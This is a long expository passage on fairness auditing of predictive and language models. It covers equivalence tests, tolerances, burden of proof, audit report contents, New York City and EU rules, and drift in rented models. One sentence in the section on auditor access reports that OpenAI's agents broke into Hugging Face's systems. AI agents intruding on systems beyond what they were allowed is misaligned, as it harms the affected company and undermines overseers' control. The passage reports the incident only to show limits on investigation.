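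To make the drift comparable between datasets, the method divides it by the standard deviation of the errors times the square root of the number of people. The result is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.358. With 400 people, it would typically reach that limit if the average errors of the younger and older halves differed by about 0.27 standard deviations.

The method then runs a similar check on how widely the errors vary, which can distinguish two faults that an auditor might otherwise confuse. An essay-scoring program might grade non-native speakers consistently too low, or it might grade some of them accurately and others almost at random. The average error reveals the first fault but can miss the second if the random errors balance out.

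*FairTree* has the same weakness as linear regression because it examines one attribute at a time. Suppose a model's scores are too high for Black men and white women, and too low by the same amount for Black women and white men. The average error is the same for both races and for both sexes, so the method doesn't make a first split and never examines combinations of race and sex. Auditors who use a search like this should also check important pairs of attributes directly.

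### Choosing the level of analysis

Pooling data can hide differences between groups, but splitting the data into smaller groups soon leaves too few cases in each to detect those differences. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 subgroups from just six characteristics, including nationality and ethnic background. An audit of 10,000 people would have an average of about four people in each subgroup.

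With groups that small, the result depends mostly on what the auditor assumes at the start. Himmelreich and colleagues compare two ways of testing whether a model meets a minimum standard in every group. The "optimist" assumes that it does unless the data show otherwise, and the "pessimist" assumes the reverse. Suppose the standard is a true positive rate of 70% and a model catches 16 of the 20 ill patients in a group. Their formula gives a plausible range of 65% to 95%, so the optimist passes the model and the pessimist doesn't. With thousands of tiny groups, the optimist would pass almost any model and the pessimist almost none.

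Sometimes the law sets the level of analysis. The Uniform Guidelines call for assessing adverse impact job by job, so Bommasani and colleagues call the pooled analysis an improper or at least incomplete way to apply them. New York City's guidance for audits of hiring tools appears to take the opposite approach, pooling a vendor's data from several employers. If no law applies, a good choice is the level at which someone makes the decision and could correct it. An applicant applies for a particular job, not to pymetrics as a whole, and the employer can change how it fills that job.

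Auditors can also pool records that come from the same model. The 1,746 positions in the hiring study used only 555 models, so on average about three positions shared each one. An auditor testing a particular model for bias could combine its positions to get more cases without mixing in other models. The applicants for each position might still differ, so it is worth checking that the gaps point in the same direction across positions.

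An auditor can also combine the evidence from many positions without pooling their selection rates. Suppose there are 50 positions, each with 50 applicants from group A and 50 from group B, and selection rates of around 50%. A gap of 10 points favors A in half the positions and B in the other half. The pooled gap is zero, and a test of any single position would detect its gap only 17% of the time. But the auditor can divide each position's gap by its standard error, square the result and add up the 50 squares. Squaring prevents gaps in opposite directions from canceling. If no position were biased, the total would average about 50 and exceed 67.5 only 5% of the time. Here it would average about 100 and exceed 67.5 about 97% of the time. The auditor would then know that some positions treat the groups differently, but not which ones.

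Auditors should choose the level at which they pool data before they see the results, because otherwise they can keep merging categories until a gap disappears. In the hiring study, merging the 34 management positions into one category would have been enough. Black applicants had an overall impact ratio of 0.87 across those positions, above 0.8, but 5 of the positions showed adverse impact on them even after the correction.

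## Showing that a difference is small enough

Choosing the level of analysis in advance stops auditors from combining results in a way that hides a gap. But finding no gap at that level doesn't show that the gap is small. To show that, auditors need an equivalence test. They choose a tolerance, the largest gap they will accept, and start by presuming that the model's true gap is at least that large. The model passes only if the data rule this out.

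The most common version is the two one-sided tests procedure. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, trace it to Donald Schuirmann, who introduced it in 1987 for drug regulation. A company that copies a drug has to show that the body absorbs the copy much as it absorbs the original, and a trial too small to detect a difference can't show this.

### The two tests and the three verdicts

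Suppose the tolerance is 5 percentage points in either direction. An unacceptable gap could favor either group, so the auditors test each possibility separately, with a 5% false alarm rate.

1. Subtract the measured gap from 5 and divide by the standard error. If the answer is above 1.645, the data rule out a gap of 5 points or more in one direction.
2. Add the measured gap to 5 and divide by the standard error. If the answer is above 1.645, the data rule out such a gap in the other direction.

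The model passes if both answers are above 1.645. The true gap can't lie in both directions at once, so a model with an unacceptable gap passes at most 5% of the time.

A 90% confidence interval, which runs 1.645 standard errors either side of the measured gap, gives the same result as the two tests. The level is 90% because each test leaves 5% at its own end. The model is within tolerance if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5, and outside tolerance if the whole interval lies beyond either limit. If the interval crosses a limit, the auditors don't have enough information to decide.

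| Measured gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Verdict | Usual significance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9 points | −12.8 to 16.8 | Not enough information | Not significant |
| 2 points | 1.5 points | −0.5 to 4.5 | Within tolerance | Not significant |
| 9 points | 1.5 points | 6.5 to 11.5 | Outside tolerance | Significant |
| 2 points | 0.5 points | 1.2 to 2.8 | Within tolerance | Significant |

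The first row has roughly the same standard error as the hospital's audit. The usual test gives the same result for the first two rows, although the first audit is consistent with a gap of nearly 17 points and the second rules out any gap above 4.5. In the last row, by contrast, there are enough records for the usual test to flag a gap that the auditors had agreed to accept.

### Car insurance prices in Illinois

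Huang and Hooker tried the procedure on prices that ProPublica had collected from 34 car insurers in 923 Illinois zip codes. All 31,382 quotes were for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher who drove a Toyota Camry and had no accidents. In 104 of the zip codes, at least half of the residents were not white. They compared prices there with prices in the other zip codes, after adjusting for average insurance losses in the area and for whether the zip code was in Chicago.

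They set two tolerances, both from existing regulatory guidance. The ratio between the two prices had to stay within the four-fifths limit, which allows one price to be up to 25% higher than the other. The gap could also be no more than 5% of the average premium, or $18.51 a year. All 34 insurers failed. Drivers in the mostly minority areas would have paid $34 to $158 (9% to 43%) more a year.

An ordinary significance test also flagged all 34, so the equivalence test changed no verdicts. But an insurer can pass a significance test because the auditors collected too few quotes, whereas to pass the equivalence test it would have needed evidence that its gap was small.

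The choice of tolerance mattered more than the choice of test. Huang and Hooker write that none of the intervals comes near the limit on the price ratio, but their full results contradict this. Under the ratio limit alone, 17 insurers would have passed, 8 would have been undecided and 9 would have failed. Every insurer failed because of the 5% limit, since even the lowest interval starts at almost 8%.

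The paper is mainly about the standard error. An insurer's program gives the same driver the same price every time, so the usual formula, which assumes random noise in the prices, doesn't apply. The corrected standard errors were between 0.69 and 1.78 times the usual ones. In an equivalence test, a standard error that is too small makes the confidence interval too narrow, so a model can pass even when the data don't show that the difference is small enough.

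Huang and Hooker also tested whether the measure of local risk was acting as a proxy for race, by checking how much its estimated effect on prices changed when they added race to the calculation. The change was statistically significant for all 34 insurers and exceeded a preset threshold of 10% for 16 of them. For this test they compared the threshold with only the estimated change, not an interval around it, so they flagged an insurer at 10.2% and cleared one at 9.3%, with no inconclusive category for results near the threshold.

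The researchers offer this as an illustration, not a finding about any one insurer. The data are neighborhood averages for a single type of driver, and the insurance industry disputes the measure of risk.

### A certificate for finding nothing

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) supports a positive claim with a different method. The method gives every record a weight and calculates how far the weights must move from equal to make the gap exactly zero. If small changes are enough, a gap of zero is plausible.

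The method doesn't assume that the data follow a bell curve. In a simulation with two groups and 2,000 records, its 95% confidence regions contained the true values 94.8% of the time, compared with 90% for a method based on resampling. With ten groups, a faster variant took about a second, while the resampling method took 23 minutes. The researchers also offer tests that look for mistreated groups but allow a tolerance, so auditors don't have to treat every tiny gap as a fault.

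The procedure's weak point is its certificate. It tests the hypothesis that every gap is exactly zero and returns "Model fairness certified" if the P value is 0.05 or more. The hospital's managers made the same inference when they went from "no significant difference" to "no bias". A model with a measured gap of 17 points could get the certificate if the standard error were 9 points, while a model with a gap of 2 points would be refused if the standard error were half a point.

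Tang and colleagues prove that a model with no gaps will lose its certificate only about 5% of the time. This protects the model's maker. Someone who relies on a certificate needs to know that a model with a large gap will rarely get one, and the procedure doesn't guarantee this when there are few records.

Their intervals are more useful than their certificate. In the COMPAS data, they estimated how much more often a high-risk label was right for Black defendants than for white defendants, and got a 90% interval of 2.2 to 5.5 points. Since the interval excludes zero, there is no certificate. On this measure, COMPAS would pass with a tolerance of 6 points and fail with 2, while a tolerance of 5 would leave the result undecided. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the calculation treats the figure for white defendants as exact.

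*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026), a follow-up by three of the researchers, replaces exact equality with a tolerance and certifies violations instead of fairness. It offers one test for formal findings, which keeps false accusations rare, and others for early warnings, which allow more false alarms in order to miss fewer violations. All of these tests are still based on the presumption that the gap is acceptable, so the absence of a finding does not show that a model is within tolerance.

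### A company's audit of its own model

Anterior, an American company, sells software that reviews requests for prior authorization, in which a doctor asks an insurer to agree in advance to cover a treatment. The software either recommends approval or passes the case to a person. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, report how the company audited it on 7,166 cases that nurses had also reviewed. They counted any disagreement with the nurse as an error and set a tolerance of 5 points.

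| Comparison | Cases | 95% interval for the gap in error rates | Company's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 6,505 | −1.7 to 0.7 points | Within tolerance |
| Ages 22–50 and 51 or over | 6,786 | −1.7 to 0.7 points | Within tolerance |
| Lower and higher income (judged by type of insurance) | 1,929 | −2.6 to 2.8 points | Within tolerance |
| Non-white and white | 920 | −4.8 to 3.7 points | Inconclusive |

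The interval for race fits inside the tolerance. But when the company adjusted for the insurers' guidelines and for one other trait at a time, the intervals slightly crossed a limit (one ran from −5.0 to 5.7), so it called the evidence inconclusive. The company also chose 95% intervals, which are stricter than the usual 90%. By a rough calculation, 90% intervals would have barely fitted, so the company could have reported a clean result by using them.

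The three passes are less impressive than they look. The software's error rate was only about 6%, so a group with an error rate of nearly 11% would still have been within tolerance. The company also added wrong approvals and unnecessary referrals to a person together, so a group with more unnecessary referrals, and therefore more delays, could have the same total if it had fewer wrong approvals. If the nurses and the software shared a bias, it would not count as an error.

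### Bounds for many groups at once

Testing many groups for equivalence makes it more likely that a badly served group passes by luck, just as running many significance tests makes a false alarm more likely. This matters if the auditors want to name the groups that the model serves well, but not if they pass the model only when every group passes, because a model that serves even one group badly then has at most a 5% chance of passing.

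To show that the gap is small enough in every group, auditors need bounds that all hold together. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate these bounds by drawing thousands of new samples at random from the audit records. In each sample, they find the largest error in any group's estimated gap. A margin wide enough to cover that error in 95% of the samples covers every group at once.

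Estimates for tiny groups vary so much that they would determine how wide the bounds are for every group. The researchers therefore scale each error by the size of the group, which gives large groups narrow bounds and tiny groups very wide ones. In a simulated example, they simultaneously bounded a model's performance on 1,275 overlapping subsets of the data.

They use a looser standard for flagging a group than for certifying one because they consider a false certificate worse than a false flag. When they looked for high false positive rates among 58 groups of COMPAS defendants, they allowed up to 10% of the flags to be wrong on average.

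Each interval must be wider if many bounds are to hold at once. With a simple correction for 58 groups, the passing audit in the second row of the first table would have an interval of −2.7 to 6.7 points instead of −0.5 to 4.5, so its result would be undecided.

### Who sets the tolerance

Statistics can't determine how large a gap is acceptable. A draft insurance rule in Colorado allows 5 percentage points for approval rates and 5% for prices, while the four-fifths rule allows much more. In Illinois, whether half of the insurers passed would have depended on which rule was used. Anterior set its own limit at the smallest difference it considered material to the work.

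A round number can also sound smaller than it is. In the hospital, the model misses 100 of every 1,000 ill patients in the larger group. A tolerance of 5 points would allow it to miss up to 150 of every 1,000 in the smaller group, which is 50% more. If auditors state the tolerance as a number of people, patients and regulators can more easily object to it before the audit starts.

Critics can reasonably object that the tolerance is arbitrary, but the same objection applies to the usual test. The largest gap a model can have and still pass that test depends on how many records the auditors happened to have. Readers can at least dispute a tolerance that the auditors state explicitly.

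Auditors must set the tolerance before anyone sees the data, because any result passes if the tolerance is wide enough. A model passes only if the tolerance is larger than the end of its interval farther from zero, which is 16.8, 4.5 and 11.5 points in the first three rows of the table. Readers who disagree with the auditors' tolerance can compare these figures with their own.

### Whether small groups can ever pass

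With 20 ill patients in the smaller group, the hospital could not show that the gap was within 5 points in either direction. Even if the model caught 18 of them, matching the larger group's 90%, the interval would run from about −11 to +11 points. The hospital would need about 130 ill patients in the smaller group to have any chance of passing, and about 1,600 to have an 80% chance if the true rates were equal. With a tolerance of 10 points, about 100 would give that 80% chance.

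The staff could ask the easier question of whether the smaller group is worse off by more than 5 points. Taking the larger group's 90% as exact, they could answer no if the model caught all 20 patients, since a model that caught 85% of such patients would catch all 20 only 4% of the time. But a fair model, with a 90% rate in both groups, would catch all 20 only 12% of the time.

The "optimist" and "pessimist" of Himmelreich and colleagues avoid comparing groups, and they can report a score instead of a verdict. The optimist reports the highest standard that no group has clearly fallen below, and the pessimist the highest that every group has clearly met. For a group of *n* people in which the model's measured rate is *m*, they calculate

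*m* ± 1.64 × √[*m*(1 − *m*) / *n*].

The optimist takes the upper figure for each group, the pessimist takes the lower figure, and each reports the smallest of the figures they took. Suppose the hospital's model catches 90% of the 380 ill patients in the larger group and 80% of the ill patients in the smaller group.

| Ill patients in the smaller group | Optimist's standard | Pessimist's standard |
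|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92.5% | 65% |
| 300 | 84% | 76% |

With 20 patients, the optimist's figure comes entirely from the larger group. Collecting more records lowers this figure and raises the pessimist's, so the optimist's figure gives a hospital that wants a good score a reason not to collect them.

Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge this danger, but in their experiments on standard datasets, the optimist's score tended to rise with more data. This is only partly reassuring, because they retrained the models on the extra data, which probably improved them. An auditor who collects more records is still testing the same model.

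The results for many small groups will therefore remain undecided. This at least gives the hospital a reason to look for more cases, which it would not have if the audit had recorded a "pass".

### Who should carry the burden of proof

An audit can have three verdicts: pass, fail and undecided. The first two both require evidence, so the burden of proof matters only for the undecided models, and someone has to decide whether people may use them.

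Huang and Hooker would put the burden on the company, since it controls the system. Cen and Alur add that if the law presumes a model complies, its maker has no incentive to hand over data that might prove otherwise. They point out that New York City's hiring law gives employers this reason to release as little as possible. The law's requirement for "statistically significant" data adds to the problem, because a significance test can reject the presumption of fairness but can never confirm it.

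The argument against reversing the burden is that it can penalize an institution for having too little data. A small hospital might have to give up a fair and useful model because the hospital treats few people from some group, and patients from that group would lose the model's help too. In their follow-up, Tang and colleagues also note that wrongly declaring a violation can be costly for a company or a regulator.

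These arguments concern different decisions. A regulator who wants to fine a company should have to prove that the gap is too large, while a company that wants to advertise its model as fair should have to prove that the gap is small enough. The hard case is a model that someone wants to use on patients before anyone can prove either. The maker should usually have the burden of proof then, because it can collect the missing records and the patients can't. If the model has clear benefits, a regulator could allow it for a limited time while the maker collects them.

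### What a pass covers

A pass applies only to the measure, groups and data tested. If the hospital showed that its true positive rates differed by less than 5 points, it would have learned nothing about false alarms, groups it had not compared, or patients unlike those in its records.

An unmeasured variable can distort the results of an equivalence test as easily as those of any other test. With enough applications, the bank in the loan example would pass at almost any tolerance, despite the hidden 10-point gap between equally qualified applicants.

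## What an audit report should say

Most people who rely on an audit never see its data. The hospital's managers, its patients and any regulator have only the report, so the auditors have to put the limits of the result into it. The hospital's staff might be tempted to write:

> The model was audited and is unbiased.

This gives no measure, groups, number of cases or version of the model, and it presents a failure to find bias as proof that there is none. Suppose that the model caught 342 of the 380 ill patients in the larger group and 17 of the 20 in the smaller group. A better sentence would be:

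> This audit was too small to show whether the model misses more ill patients in the smaller group than in the larger one.

A manager who reads only that line will know that nobody has cleared the model. The figures can follow:

> Version 3.2 of the model caught 90% of ill patients in the larger group (342 of 380) and 85% in the smaller group (17 of 20). The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 5 points in the smaller group's favor to 26 points against it. The audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 31 points or more. The staff did not compare patients by age, sex or any other trait.

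The range is a 95% confidence interval, calculated with a formula suited to small samples. If the staff later collected enough cases to pass an equivalence test, they could make a positive claim, such as "Last year's records rule out a gap of 5 points or more between these two groups."

### What a reader needs to know

The table lists what the full report should contain, with invented entries for the hospital.

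| Item | Why a reader needs it | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | "Unbiased" has several meanings | True positive rates in the two groups differ by less than 5 points |
| Variables checked, and known ones left out | The result doesn't cover anything off the list | Checked: group. Left out: age, sex, how late patients sought care |
| How the auditors made the list | Shows how likely they were to miss something | Taken from hospital policy, with no search for other cues |
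| Counts by group and outcome | A large total can hide a tiny group | Ill: 380 and 20. Healthy: 9,120 and 480 |
| Interval and minimum detectable difference | Separates a small gap from a small sample | −5 to 26 points; 31 points |
| Exclusions | The people left out may differ from the rest | 212 patients who moved to another hospital before a diagnosis |
| Missing labels | People of unknown group could change the result | 300 more patients, 12 of them ill; the model caught 9 of the 12 |
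| Number of tests | Auditors can pick the one that looks best | One, chosen before anyone saw the data |
| Access | Limits what the auditors could check | Staff ran the model but could not see its code |
| Version and date | Another version may behave differently | Version 3.2, threshold 0.4, records from 2025 |

Readers can use these entries to do their own calculations. For example, the 12 ill patients whose group is unknown are a tiny share of 10,000 records, but they matter when only 20 ill patients are known to belong to the smaller group. The model missed three of the 12. If those three all belonged to the smaller group and the other nine did not, that group's true positive rate would be 17 of 23, or 74%. If the nine belonged to it and the three did not, the rate would be 26 of 29, or 90%.

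An audit report should explain how the auditors made their list of biases in more detail than reports usually do. A clean result is worth much less if the list leaves out many possible biases. Readers can't count the missing ones, but they should trust a list that came from a systematic search more than one copied from a policy document.

Excluding even a few responses can distort a result if the exclusions are related to what the auditors are measuring. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how language models judge startup founders, and 251 of the 248,400 responses were in the wrong format. In one model's run, these failures were concentrated among certain founders, including those with minority names and those from less prestigious universities. Dropping them would have made the model's preference for elite universities look larger than it was, so Facchini recovered every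 response with one fixed rule. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), an audit of five language models, accounts for all 40,726 of its requests by type and reports that 0.4% of the responses were unreadable even after a retry.

Auditors should report how many tests they ran, because the number affects how readers should interpret clean results as well as false alarms. An auditor who tries six measures and reports only the one without a significant gap can make a biased model look clean. Auditors should also explain how they corrected for the number of tests.

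### What access the auditors had

Outsiders often want to see inside a model, while its maker wants to protect trade secrets. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much difference access makes. They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model's inner workings the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditor network was.

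One task was to estimate the gap in average predictions between two groups, for 1,650 small models. More queries and a larger network helped the auditor more than seeing inside the models. Another task was to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real answer to a query or swapped in its answer to a different one. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive in that task.

These were small artificial models with five inputs, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to real ones, but the two results are consistent. Query access is enough to compare a model's answers for two groups, provided the answers are genuine. An audit report should therefore say who ran the model and how the auditors know it was the one in use. If the maker supplied a spreadsheet of predictions, trust in a finding of no bias depends on the maker's honesty.

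Goyal and colleagues also describe an outside investigation that shows why readers need this information, although it was not about bias. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. A reader who knows these limits will be less reassured by what the investigators did not find.

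### The Audit Disclosure Standard

Some audits compare several ways of reducing a model's bias and recommend one. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) proposes the Audit Disclosure Standard, a list of nine items that these audits should report.

| Field | What to report |
|---|---|
| 1. Candidates | Every method that the audit could have recommended |
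| 2. Selection rule | How the audit chose, including how it broke ties |
| 3. Identical candidates | Methods that gave exactly the same predictions |
| 4. Rerun baseline | How much the result changes between runs with all labels present |
| 5. Available labels | The share of people whose group is known |
| 6. Pattern of missing labels | Whether some groups lose more labels than others |
| 7. Combined groups | Gaps for combinations such as race and sex |
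| 8. Worst-served group | Its accuracy, alongside accuracy for everyone |
| 9. Identity of that group | Which group it is, and how often that changes |

Tomar based the standard on an experiment with American census survey data. The audit covered four tasks, such as predicting whether someone has a job, and recommended one of five methods: an ordinary model or one of four alternatives meant to reduce bias. Tomar hid some people's race and sex from the methods and checked whether the audit's recommendation changed. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of 22,400 comparisons.

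When Tomar kept every label and reran the audit with a different random seed, the number that controls its random steps, the recommendation changed in 53.8% of comparisons. The audit was unstable even with every label, but a reader who saw only the 37.3% figure would blame the missing labels.

The comparison is not quite fair, because each rerun also drew a different sample of people. As Tomar acknowledges, reruns on the same people would probably have changed the recommendation less often, so the experiment doesn't prove that missing labels have no effect of their own. Tomar also hid labels only from the methods and always used the complete labels to measure the gaps, so the result shouldn't reassure an auditor who doesn't know which patients belong to which group.

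The experiment also shows why the audit should report which candidates make identical predictions. With every label hidden, the recommendation changed 60.2% of the time, the only setting in which the rate exceeded the rerun baseline. But two of the bias-reducing methods have no effect without group labels, so they produced exactly the same predictions as the ordinary model, and the audit chose among the three by alphabetical order. When Tomar counted the three as one method, the rate fell to 43.7%.

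Another method sets a different threshold for each group to make their error rates more equal. When it narrowed a gap by race or by sex, it made some combination of race and sex worse off 94.2% of the time, compared with a baseline of 55.0% from reruns of the ordinary model. The method had mostly made the model worse for everyone rather than shifting harm onto a particular subgroup. Accuracy fell by 13.3 points both overall and for the worst-served combination. Only 1.7% of these cases met the audit's own minimum for accuracy, and in those, some combination was worse off 61.7% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from the baseline.

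For a clean audit of a single model, the first three fields become a list of every model version and measure the auditors tried. The other six apply almost unchanged. But the standard has no field for minimum detectable differences, unlisted variables or the model's version. The hospital's staff could fill in all nine fields without telling readers that the audit would usually miss a 10-point gap.

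### Audit cards and medical guidelines

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) covers much of what Tomar leaves out. It proposes a standard summary with six parts: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. In each part, auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

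Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a full one. The average was 1.25 for what the auditors evaluated, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. These reports mostly concern abilities and dangers rather than bias, and they date from 2023 to 2025, so current bias audits may be better or worse. The scores also measure openness rather than quality, so a report could get full marks on outside review by stating that there was none and explaining why.

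In medicine, researchers who develop or test a prediction model can follow TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024. Researchers who follow it justify their sample size, give confidence intervals for the model's performance overall and in important subgroups, and describe anything they did about fairness. Reporting all of this would have exposed the weakness of the hospital's audit. Researchers should also justify the size of each group they compare, not only of the whole sample.

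STANDING Together, a set of recommendations from the same year, focuses on the data. People who publish a health dataset should describe which groups are missing or underrepresented and how staff recorded traits such as ethnicity. People who use the dataset should identify groups at risk of harm and check how well the model works for them. Of the four, STANDING Together is the most useful for deciding whether an audit's records resemble the patients the model will be used on, but it is less useful for judging whether the auditors could have found a gap.

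### What New York City requires

Local Law 144 turns some of these items into legal duties for employers that use automated hiring tools. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer must post a summary of the latest bias audit on its website. The summary has to include:

- the date of the audit and the source of its data
- the number of applicants, the selection rate and the impact ratio for each category of sex, race or ethnicity, and their combinations
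- the number of people whose category is unknown.

For a tool that gives scores, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median.

The counts are the best feature of this rule, because readers can use them to calculate what the summary leaves out. In the city's worked example, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.84. An employer could report that every racial group passes the four-fifths test. But the 95% interval for the gap in selection rates runs from 2 to 14 points, so the difference is statistically significant. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.74 to 0.96, so the data don't establish that the true ratio is above 0.8.

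Some ratios in the example depend on a single person. The tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would be 0.90.

Auditors may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must still publish its size and selection rate and explain why they left it out. A percentage is a poor guide to whether a group is large enough to measure. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, a category of 1,900 people could be left out, although it is large enough to reveal a fairly small gap. In the city's second example, which has only 168 applicants, a category of four people has to stay in. Three of the four score above the median, so the category's rate is 75%, tied for the highest of any combined group. If the fourth had also scored above the median, the rate would have been 100%, and the other top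 group's ratio would have fallen from 1 to 0.75.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) also says employers can rely on an audit that pools records from several employers, even if they used the tool to fill different kinds of jobs. An employer that already uses the tool must contribute its own records. The summary must give the source of the data but need not give a separate result for each employer or job, so readers could not detect the kind of cancellation that pooling hid in the pymetrics records.

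The rule doesn't require a confidence interval, minimum detectable difference or version number. The law also doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result, though other laws still prohibit discrimination. *Null Compliance* (2024), an academic study of the law, uses the term "disparate impact audit" instead of "bias audit" because the audits measure only one kind of bias, by race and gender. Employers could do the same at no cost, and readers would be less likely to think a good ratio means the tool has no bias of any kind.

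### Whether employers comply

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing problems with how the city handled complaints and checked employers. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the state's auditors found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, while the city had found one. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* notes that the city has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

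In a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller's office said the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. A jobseeker who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company uses no such tool or has broken the law. The posted audits may also understate how biased these tools are overall, since an employer with a bad result has a reason not to post it.

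### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act will require companies that make high-risk systems, which include hiring tools and many medical devices, to examine their training and test data for gaps and for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They will also have to take steps to prevent and correct those biases. The Act doesn't set a tolerance for bias, so two companies could meet this duty with very different limits.

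These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

### How long a result lasts

New York City lets an employer rely on an audit for one year. That may be reasonable for a model that the employer runs itself and doesn't change. But many companies now rent language models from providers that can alter or withdraw them at any time.

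Facchini tested what this does to audit results. Models from five providers decided whether to invest in a startup, and how much. Facchini kept the pitch the same and varied the founder's name and university. Facchini audited four models in September 2025, then ran more audits in September 2026 and again five weeks later. The clearest effect was a preference for founders from elite universities such as Harvard. Facchini uses this preference as a large, measurable effect to follow over time. It is not bias by a protected attribute, and Facchini doesn't claim that it is unfair.

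Only one of the four original models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name after a year. Its preference for elite universities had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested, and its preference for French over white American names had shrunk from 0.30 to zero. In a strict test that allowed for differences between individual names, neither change was significant by itself, but the nine effects in the audit had changed significantly as a set (P = 0.005). When Facchini repeated the audit five weeks later, no effect had changed detectably.

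The model's name included a date, which is supposed to identify a fixed version, and both audits used the same prompts. But the first audit did not record which version the provider's system reported using, so the evidence that both audits tested the same model is incomplete. Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI changed the model itself or only the way it ran, though the distinction doesn't matter to a company relying on the first audit.

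The other three models had gone, and their replacements behaved differently. This table gives the preference for elite universities in standard deviations.

| Provider | Original, September 2025 | Replacement, September 2026 | Replacement, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Google | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.61 (newer version) |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Mistral | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

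The preference was always for elite founders, but its size and form changed. DeepSeek's original model funded elite founders slightly more often than others (a gap of 7 points) and gave the elite founders it funded about €30,000 more. Its replacement funded elite founders far more often (a gap of 33 points) but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have thought the preference had mostly disappeared. For Mistral, the figure in the table doubled because the amounts became less spread out, while the gap in euros fell slightly.

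A year is therefore too long for a rented model, and no other fixed period would be safe. Anthropic's model showed a significantly stronger preference after five weeks, up from 0.71 to 0.88, although its name had not changed. Providers' notice of changes ranged from none to six months. Facchini recommends that providers attach a version number to every response and that companies repeat the audit whenever the model changes. Because changes can go unannounced, it would also be sensible to run a small, fixed set of test cases every week or month.

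Facchini also recommends auditing whole classes of models instead of single ones. This works well for finding a bias the models share, such as the preference for elite universities. It helps less when an audit finds no bias, because the next model may have a bias that the earlier ones lacked.

An audit can go out of date even if the model stays the same. Staufer and colleagues recommend that auditors list in advance the changes that would make their result obsolete, such as further training, a new component or a new use. The hospital's list should include a new threshold and a change in the kinds of patients it treats.

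### What unit a result covers

A hospital may also use several models together. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studied teams of five copies of a language model that decide how urgently an emergency patient needs care. The copies first answer separately, then discuss the case for two rounds, and a final step combines their answers. The researchers tested five models and four team designs, which differed in which copies could read which answers. They used 120 real emergency cases and changed only the patient's race or sex.

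Switching a patient's race from white to Black changed the urgency in 6% to 11% of the models' separate answers, usually raising it. This gap remained in the teams' final decisions, which gave Black patients more urgent care on average in all 20 combinations of model and design. The largest gap was 0.069 of a level on a five-level scale, equivalent to moving about one patient in 14 up by one level.

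Ordinary checks would have missed this. The models were about equally accurate for both races. Neither telling the final step to be fair nor removing every mention of race from its input made much difference. In one follow-up, the researchers examined 1,983 written explanations from cases where the patient's race had changed the team's decision, and none mentioned race.

Wang and colleagues conclude that current audits "can certify the parts but never the committed decision". For race, this is too strong, because an auditor who changed the patient's race and compared a single model's answers would have found a gap in the same direction as the team's. That audit could not have predicted the size of the team's gap. By the researchers' figures, the team's gap was at least as large as its members' in 13 of the 20 combinations and smaller in the other seven, and no design was safest for every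 model. The individual figures are rough, because they come from 120 cases and the researchers did not test them for significance.

The models showed no sex bias in their separate answers or in the teams' final decisions. But in one design, a preference for ordering scans for male patients appeared during the discussion. The scan gap changed in ten cases between the separate answers and the first round of discussion, each time in men's favor. That would happen by chance only about once in 500 times, although such a pattern could have turned up in any of six kinds of care and four designs. The preference vanished before the final decision, so an audit that reported no sex bias in the team's decisions would have been correct. The preference would be a problem if doctors read the discussion and acted on it.

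Auditors should therefore test the whole system that produces the decision, and describe it in the report. For the hospital, that means the model and its threshold. If nurses can overrule the model, a result for the model alone doesn't cover the care patients get.

### The cost of fuller reporting

Most of these items take little work to report, because the auditors already know them. Tomar estimates that the nine fields require only one rerun and a few extra calculations on existing data. The hospital's staff could fill in their table in an afternoon.

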